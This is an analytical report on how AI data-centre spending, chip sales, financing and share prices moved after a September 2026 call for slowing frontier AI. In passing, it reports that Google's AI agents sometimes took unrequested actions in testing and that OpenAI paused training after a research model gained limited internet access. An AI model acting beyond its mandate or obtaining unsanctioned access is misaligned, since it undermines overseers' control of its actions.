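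In *Madness and mayhem*, a note published on 10 November, after the slowdown call, Azhar (2026) estimated that the AI industry's revenue had reached an annual rate of $345 billion. That was 4.2 times the level a year earlier, or growth of about 43% a quarter. Azhar thought Anthropic had fallen back in line with the rest of the industry when its growth dropped from 147% a quarter to 45%, though many people took the drop for a stall. Large companies outside the technology industry also told Azhar's team that they meant to spend more on AI in 2027. The warnings had not visibly driven customers away by November, but this evidence doesn't show that demand will grow for as long as the new data centres need to earn money.

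### The reasons executives gave

Hood and Jassy attributed their plans mainly to a shortage of capacity. On a call about a quarter in which Microsoft had spent less than expected, Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Jassy said customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, and that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That rate comes to roughly 570,000 chips in three months, but some are Amazon's own designs, which are not equivalent to the GPUs Oracle installs.

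Jassy also called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and argued that Amazon had to invest to remain a leader. This is close to Gil Luria's account of a race in which everyone has to keep building. But Jassy expected six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most large businesses using several of them. If he is right, and one developer slowed down, AWS could replace some of the lost business by running models from that developer's rivals. That fits Dan Ives's argument better than Luria's.

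According to Yicai, Satya Nadella told analysts on Microsoft's call that one of the company's three areas of focus was building trust through controls that keep AI agents safe and secure. He presented safety as a reason for customers to buy Microsoft's products, which fits his reserved response to Amodei in September.

In a quarterly filing to regulators, Alphabet disclosed that AI agents built by Google had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). This was one of the problems that had alarmed Amodei. The filing also listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, so Alphabet evidently did not consider the risk a reason to stop buying.

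Executives' statements to investors are weak evidence of what they privately fear, because a chief executive who expected a slowdown to reduce demand would have good reasons not to say so on a results call. Spending forecasts are somewhat more reliable, since investors can compare them with actual spending a few months later.

### More chips and fewer buildings at Microsoft

Microsoft's results contain one sign that its construction might be slowing, although the change began before the slowdown call. About three-quarters of its spending in the latest quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. According to Cailian Press, the share had been about 66% in each of the three quarters before that and about half a year earlier. Applying those shares to total spending gives the following rough amounts:

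| Quarter | Chips and other short-lived assets | Buildings, land and other long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $34 billion | $11 billion |

Spending on chips and other short-lived assets almost doubled in a year, while spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third. This pattern would fit a decision to finish current data centres and start fewer new ones, because companies buy the chips last.

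There are more innocent explanations. Data centre leases normally count as long-lived assets, so late deliveries from landlords would reduce this part of Microsoft's spending. The accounting change may have reduced it too. Higher memory prices also raise the share spent on chips and servers. Microsoft has been short of computing capacity for years, so it has reason to fill its existing buildings as quickly as possible. Yicai reported that Microsoft added 24 data centres during the quarter.

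If late deliveries are the main cause, Microsoft's spending on long-lived assets should recover once the landlords hand over the buildings. Several more quarters of decline while customers are still waiting for capacity would be a stronger sign that Microsoft expects to need less new capacity later in the decade.

### New deals, old commitments and delays

Companies made several large commitments after 14 September, in addition to the data-centre leases that Anthropic began signing around the end of that month:

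- By 13 October, Microsoft had announced its biggest investment yet in chips of its own design, according to a headline linked in Yicai's report.
- In late October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. This is about two-thirds of the most it expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.
- In the same week, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX had completed $40 billion of debt financing. Ma reported these deals and Meta's plan as examples of the industry's demand for capital.
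- Amazon said it intended to offer Trainium, its own AI chip, outside AWS from late 2027.

Companies can use the money they raise for many purposes, so the financing is weaker evidence than an order for chips. Still, Meta would be unlikely to ask shareholders for $95 billion if it planned to build much less. Musk's borrowing is also telling because he had publicly agreed with Amodei in September. His company rents out GPUs, so he could support slower progress in frontier models and still borrow heavily six weeks later.

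The commitments in Alphabet's quarterly report are much larger, but they are totals at the end of September, and Alphabet had probably agreed to most of them before the selloff. Its $924.4 billion of purchase commitments is more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, but it covers many years and includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun, and had guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Like Anthropic's contracts, these make a sudden stop expensive, but they don't show that Alphabet made new decisions after hearing the warnings.

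The cloud companies' backlogs have the same limitation. At the end of September, Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1*. AWS's had at least doubled, to $578 billion, and Alphabet's was $567.7 billion. If each backlog includes all of Anthropic's minimum payments, Anthropic accounts for about 7% of Microsoft's, 19% of AWS's and 21% of Alphabet's. Another $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, so Alphabet has helped finance one of its own customers.

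Alphabet's capital spending may also understate how much AI hardware it buys. The company has begun to sell complete systems built around its own chips, and equipment it holds for sale counts as inventory, not capital spending. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but if most of it is AI systems, its capital spending leaves out several billion dollars' worth of hardware purchases.

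The clearest case of delayed spending was at Microsoft, where deliveries were late because suppliers had not finished capacity that the company wanted. This is almost the opposite of the cancelled orders that Chuck Carlson had warned about. Delays like this reduce spending in one quarter and normally increase it in a later one. A customer that no longer wanted the capacity would be more likely to welcome a delay or use it as an excuse to renegotiate.

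### What the suppliers sold

Chip makers' sales can be used to check what the hyperscalers say about themselves, because cancelled orders should reduce those sales. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. SK Hynix, one of the memory makers whose shares fell on 14 September, reported quarterly earnings in October that were far higher than analysts expected, according to Ma.

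Nvidia's result is more informative than those of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon because its quarter ended about a month later, and nearly half of that quarter came after the slowdown call. If large customers had refused deliveries or cancelled orders for immediate shipment, some of the damage would probably have appeared in these figures.

But revenue mostly reflects orders that customers placed months earlier. Suppose a chip maker has $300 billion of unfilled orders and can deliver $100 billion a quarter. If new orders fall from $100 billion to $50 billion a quarter, its sales can stay at $100 billion a quarter for six more quarters before it runs short of orders. A chip maker with a long backlog can therefore be among the last companies to report a slowdown after its customers start ordering less.

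Nvidia, which has invested in some of its customers and backed their data-centre loans, became more cautious about such support. Croucher reported that it would now be "disciplined and selective". Hyperscalers can mostly borrow without Nvidia's help, but neoclouds and developers depend on it more. If Nvidia backs fewer loans, some of them will have to buy fewer chips or pay more interest. This may be the most important change in any large supplier's plans after the selloff, but it concerns who pays for construction and has no obvious connection with Amodei's request.

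### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was a small test of whether stopping frontier development changes plans for data centres.

Microsoft, which rents compute to OpenAI, still had more demand than it could supply four weeks after the pause ended, and it expected to spend more in the next quarter. This is consistent with builders having ignored the pause, though it would have been surprising if they hadn't.

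The 12-day pause was far too short to affect many orders. Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or about $1.6 billion for every 12 days. If the paused work used 30% of that compute, the pause freed about $0.5 billion of it, or 1% of the year's budget. OpenAI would normally still owe rent on the idle chips, and it resumed training long before a builder could have changed its construction plans.

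OpenAI also stopped alone and for a specific reason, so builders could reasonably expect it to resume once it had dealt with the problem. The slowdown Luria described would involve all the leading developers at once, perhaps with no date for resuming. Even if no builder changed its orders because of the 12-day pause, that would be very weak evidence of how builders would respond to a year without new frontier models.

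Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, is a somewhat better test because the delay is longer and Anthropic announced it in advance, so builders had time to take it into account. But Anthropic still owes its cloud suppliers their minimum payments. Its commitment to Microsoft alone runs from November 2026 to May 2033, according to Herrera, and six weeks is less than 2% of that period. A delay would probably reduce construction only if it lasted long enough for Anthropic to sign smaller contracts or for its suppliers to doubt that it could pay.

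## Other pressures on spending in October and November 2026

AI shares fell much further in November than on 14 September, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the slowdown call. Investors worried that hyperscalers were spending more cash than they took in, that voters had turned against data centres, and that interest rates would keep rising. Nvidia was also without its chief executive for part of the month. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 18% from its October record to its low on 20 November, and by 4 December it had recovered just under a third of that loss.

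### Three selloffs and a partial recovery

On 22 October, before the hyperscalers reported their results, the Nasdaq lost 2.6% and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). A week later Alphabet's shares fell about 12% in their worst day on record. Ma reported that Alphabet's cash flow had become more negative while the company continued with its spending plans. The shares had risen on 14 September, when investors were talking about less construction. Both reactions fit Gil Luria's argument that shareholders may prefer a hyperscaler to build less.

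The Dow rose 3% the day after the midterm elections of 3 November, its best performance after a midterm since 1982, but the market reversed on 5 November. According to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia lost 9.3%, AMD 17.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%.

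In *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, Compton (2026) also attributed the fall to the election. The one-day delay slightly weakens that explanation, but the companies that depend most on construction fell furthest, which supports it.

The Nasdaq had regained some ground by 13 November, when it closed at 25,136, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). Anthropic went public the following week. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, but more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% as the whole market dropped, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*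 (2026) reported.

The weekly changes below come from the closing levels at each end of the week.

| Period | Dow | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq's closing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | down 3.4% | down 4.4% | down 5.5% | 24,315 |
| 19 November | down 2.2% | down 2.0% | down 2.3% | 23,879 |
| 20 November | down 1.9% | down 3.7% | down 5.3% | 22,618 |
| Week to 20 November | down 8.0% | down 8.6% | down 10.0% | 22,618 |
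| Week to 27 November | up 5.5% | up 5.6% | up 6.7% | 24,130 |
| 4 December | down 0.8% | down 1.5% | down 2.4% | 24,187 |

Xinhua called the week to 20 November the worst since April 2025 for all three indexes, while Croucher called it the Nasdaq's steepest weekly drop since 2020. The Nasdaq lost almost exactly 10% in both the November week and the April 2025 week, so the difference between the two descriptions is trivial.

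Wall Street rebounded in the week to 27 November, its best week in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. Shares fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The Nasdaq closed that day 7.6% below its close on 14 September, the day of the selloff, although the hyperscalers had barely changed their spending plans.

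刘 reported that Dan Ives blamed the November rout on the large sum Anthropic's offering had drawn out of other shares, a stronger dollar, persistent inflation, the likelihood of another Federal Reserve rate rise, and the possibility that the Democrats' victory would bring stricter AI rules and slower construction. Only the prospect of stricter rules has much connection with Amodei's appeal. The offering was probably a small factor, because $81 billion is about 2% of the more than $4 trillion that Nasdaq companies lost that week.

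### Nvidia's leadership crisis

Jensen Huang quit as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese asset. After he left, reports emerged on 20 November that the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Nvidia's shares soared.

None of this is direct evidence about demand for chips. A company that needs GPUs still needs them when the supplier's chief executive resigns, and Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue had more than doubled. But it is hard to tell how much of the selloff was specific to Nvidia.

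Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November, which cut the company's value by about $0.9 trillion to a little over $3 trillion. That was less than a quarter of the total lost by Nasdaq companies. On 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 14%, while AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%, so investors were selling shares across the industry. The comparison is imperfect, because an inquiry into the accounts of the largest chip maker could also make investors doubt its competitors and customers.

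On 4 December, chip makers' shares fell by even more similar amounts. Senators had questioned Nvidia's Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of the company's chips, and Semafor reported that Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Nvidia's shares fell 7.81%. But Broadcom fell 7.82% and AMD 8.02%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and neither had a late filing. The bad news about OpenAI, which affects every chip maker, probably explains more of that day's fall than Nvidia's own problems do.

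### Cash, debt and interest rates

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mainly out of the cash they earned, but that was already changing in 2025. They issued more than $100 billion of corporate bonds that year, over three times the average of the previous five years, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). In November the European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 at most of the American hyperscalers, Croucher reported.

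The ECB cited forecasts that total spending would reach $5.5 trillion by 2030. If it does, the companies would have to raise $550 billion from lenders or shareholders for every 10% that their operating cash does not cover.

Much of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. A hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record a lease as a debt until the data centre goes into use. A lease on a building due to open in 2028 can therefore commit a company to years of payments without adding to its reported debt in 2026.

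Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB put such commitments at more than $4 trillion across eight companies in mid-2026. A day earlier, the Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion across seven. These totals are not forecasts of losses, and both probably include some money more than once. The ECB's eight companies include both Anthropic and the cloud companies it rents from, so the ECB's total could include both Anthropic's promise to pay Google and Google's promise to pay for chips.

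The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warned that circular financing was making it hard to gauge underlying demand. When a chip maker helps pay for its customer's chips, the sale depends partly on how much the chip maker is willing to finance. Chip sales, including Nvidia's, are therefore weaker evidence that demand is strong.

Interest rates also stayed high. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.02% on 4 December, about the same as in mid-September, and traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Rising rates made new data centres harder to justify, but they did not trigger the worst days of the selloff. Yields fell on those days (5 November, 20 November and 4 December) because investors who sold shares bought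 government bonds for safety.

The table shows the effect on a hypothetical $10 billion data centre, with $8 billion of chips and a $2 billion building that lasts 20 years. The figures are what it must earn each year, after running costs, to repay its financing with interest over the life of each asset. The lifetimes and interest rates are assumptions, but a rate of 6% to 7% is realistic, since highly rated bonds for Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, yielded 6.58% in 2025.

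| Cost of finance | If chips last five years | If chips last four years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.07 billion | $2.48 billion |
| 7% | $2.14 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 10% | $2.35 billion | $2.76 billion |

An extra percentage point on the interest rate raises the required income by only about 3%, because most of the money is spent on chips that have to earn back their cost quickly at any interest rate. Shortening the chips' working life by a year raises it by about 20%. Oracle's success in renting out GPUs more than four years old is therefore more reassuring than a small cut in interest rates would be.

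Higher rates still stop projects that would barely have made a profit. A data centre that earns $2.12 billion a year makes about $46 million at a rate of 6% and loses about $20 million at 7%. Higher rates also hurt neoclouds more than hyperscalers. A builder paying 10% needs 13% more income from the same data centre than one paying 6%, and the two compete for the same customers.

### Are AI sales growing fast enough?

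Azhar estimated that the AI industry took in $188 billion in the 12 months to October, less than a quarter of the nearly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026. The comparison makes the spending look worse than it is, because data centres earn money for years and AI sales had reached an annual rate of $345 billion by October.

It is fairer to compare annual sales with the annual income the new data centres need. Ma cites projections that the hyperscalers would spend about $1.8 trillion over 2026 and 2027. If all of it went into data centres like the one in the table, at 7% and with five-year chips, those data centres would need to earn about $385 billion a year. That is 12% more than the industry's annual sales rate in October, and it excludes the cost of electricity, staff and research.

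The estimate is rough, because it leaves out data centres from earlier years, which also have to earn money, but counts warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as AI. Still, it shows how much depends on growth. At the recent pace of 43% a quarter, sales would pass $385 billion before the end of the year and would soon cover the other costs as well. If sales levelled off at $345 billion, they would not be enough to repay the data centres' financing.

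At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Press reports blamed the weak sales on a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Shares in Oracle, one of OpenAI's suppliers, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

Total demand may have kept growing despite OpenAI's stall, because customers may have moved to Anthropic, whose revenue was still growing by 45% a quarter on Azhar's figures. Those figures end in October, so they cannot show whether rivals gained what OpenAI lost or whether growth slowed across the industry in November.

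Anthropic's offering made it easier for the company, a large customer, to pay its bills. It raised $81 billion, more than the $70.7 billion of obligations it had due in the 12 months from the end of September. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, Fortune reported. Investors were evidently still willing to finance a leading developer during a rout.

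### Voters, Congress and the proposed laws

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships in the midterms, and Stanciuc reported that voters had backed limits on data centres. The main complaint was the price of electricity. Croucher cited research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research that found data centres raise power prices, more for households than for businesses. This opposition is largely separate from Amodei's warning, because people would object to their power bills just as much if frontier models stopped improving.

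The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it had not acted on data centres by early December. The consultancy Oxford Economics, which Ma cited just before the election, thought a nationwide pause on new projects unlikely and expected any federal AI law to take time. It expected state and local governments to have more influence, and thought elections in Texas, the Southeast and the Midwest would matter most because so many data centres are there.

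Neither of the best-known federal proposals is mainly about construction. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and the waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. A company could comply with all of these measures and keep building data centres.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It also targets models, but it could hurt construction more than Amodei's plan because it would remove much of the demand for training. This is close to the binding stop after which Luria expected hyperscalers to "digest what they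 have". Casar's narrower priority for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI, would mostly affect research. Research and development used most of Anthropic's computing budget.

A local ban on data centres and a national ban on training advanced models could both reduce capital spending, but they would have opposite effects on rents. A local ban would limit supply, so rents at existing data centres would rise if customers still wanted compute. A national ban would leave those data centres with fewer customers, so rents would fall.

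### Limits on power and buildings

UBS estimated that about 30% of the data-centre capacity America planned to add in 2028 could be at risk, as reported in *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion* (Duprey, 2026). The estimate covers proposed capacity, not money that companies have already committed. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had earlier described the company's forecast as "supply-constrained", and Nvidia named power, land, buildings, cooling and labour among the bottlenecks. Hock Tan, who runs Broadcom, said that land, power and finished buildings "dictate timing" for large data centres.

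Investors seem to have taken these limits seriously, judging by share prices. Between 7 October and 6 November, Nvidia fell 21%, Broadcom 22% and Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, 21%. Equinix and Digital Realty, two large data-centre landlords, fell by less than 2% and about 3.5% respectively. This pattern fits a shortage of sites better than an expected loss of tenants, because landlords that already have permits and power gain when others cannot get them, whereas fear of losing tenants should have pushed their shares down much further. But landlords also have long leases and many tenants that do not build AI, so their shares would probably have held up better in any case.

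A shortage of sites mainly delays spending. Suppose a company plans to open ten $10 billion data centres in 2028 and three of them slip by a year. If it waits to buy their chips, $24 billion of its spending moves from 2028 to 2029. This is a nuisance for the hyperscaler, but its suppliers may have trouble. Nvidia had $279 billion of supply obligations, mostly for memory for its next generation of chips, and it would have to pay for that memory even if customers had nowhere to install the chips.

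### Could slower building make the boom last?

Ed Yardeni, the Wall Street veteran whom Ma quoted in October, thought financial, physical and political limits would all help the boom last. When capital is harder to get, companies have to choose projects more carefully, which lowers the risk of overbuilding. Yardeni expected hyperscalers to keep their access to finance and keep spending. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners made a similar argument after the November rout, telling Reuters that a slowdown would "extend the cycle over a longer time period". Oxford Economics said slower construction would also ease inflation, taking some pressure off interest rates.

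Other fund managers expected growth to slow but didn't call the slowdown healthy or dangerous. Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management said in *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026) that growth in AI capital spending had peaked in the third quarter and would decline gradually. Omar Aguilar of Schwab Asset Management said some technology companies were already "reducing their CapEx". The October forecasts offer little support for Aguilar's claim, since Microsoft's small cut was the only reduction among the largest builders.

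The argument that AI spending will last also depends on who finances it. Slok (2026) argued in a paper for an ECB forum that pension funds and insurers are safer lenders than banks, because pensioners, unlike depositors, cannot withdraw their money overnight. On this view, lenders to a data centre that lasts 20 years should be able to wait that long for repayment.

But most of the money in a data centre goes on chips, which do not last 20 years. The ECB's list of resemblances to 2008 included loans that outlast the assets they paid for. Suppose a builder borrows the full $10 billion for the data centre described above and repays it in equal annual instalments over 20 years at 7%. After five years it still owes $8.6 billion, although the chips have worn out and only the $2 billion building is left. The builder then has to borrow again for new chips or find another use for the building, and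 even a lender that does not ask for its money back early can lose it.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) call debts of this kind outside the companies' accounts "shadow borrowing". They warned that trouble could spread when the borrowers need to refinance or lenders call on guarantees. In its review, published on 18 November, two days before the Nasdaq reached its low, the ECB said that a loss of confidence after disappointing news about AI adoption could spread from shares to other markets. But Croucher noted that, by the ECB's account, hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

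Each argument may be right about different builders. A hyperscaler with a profitable business can delay a project, pay a little more interest and continue later, but a neocloud that has to refinance may not be able to wait. Ma reported that neoclouds' borrowing costs had soared and that some might have to pull back. Azhar called neoclouds the "weak link" and expected new restrictions to favour hyperscalers. If hyperscalers take over the customers that neoclouds can no longer afford to serve, total spending could keep rising while some of the most indebted builders fail.
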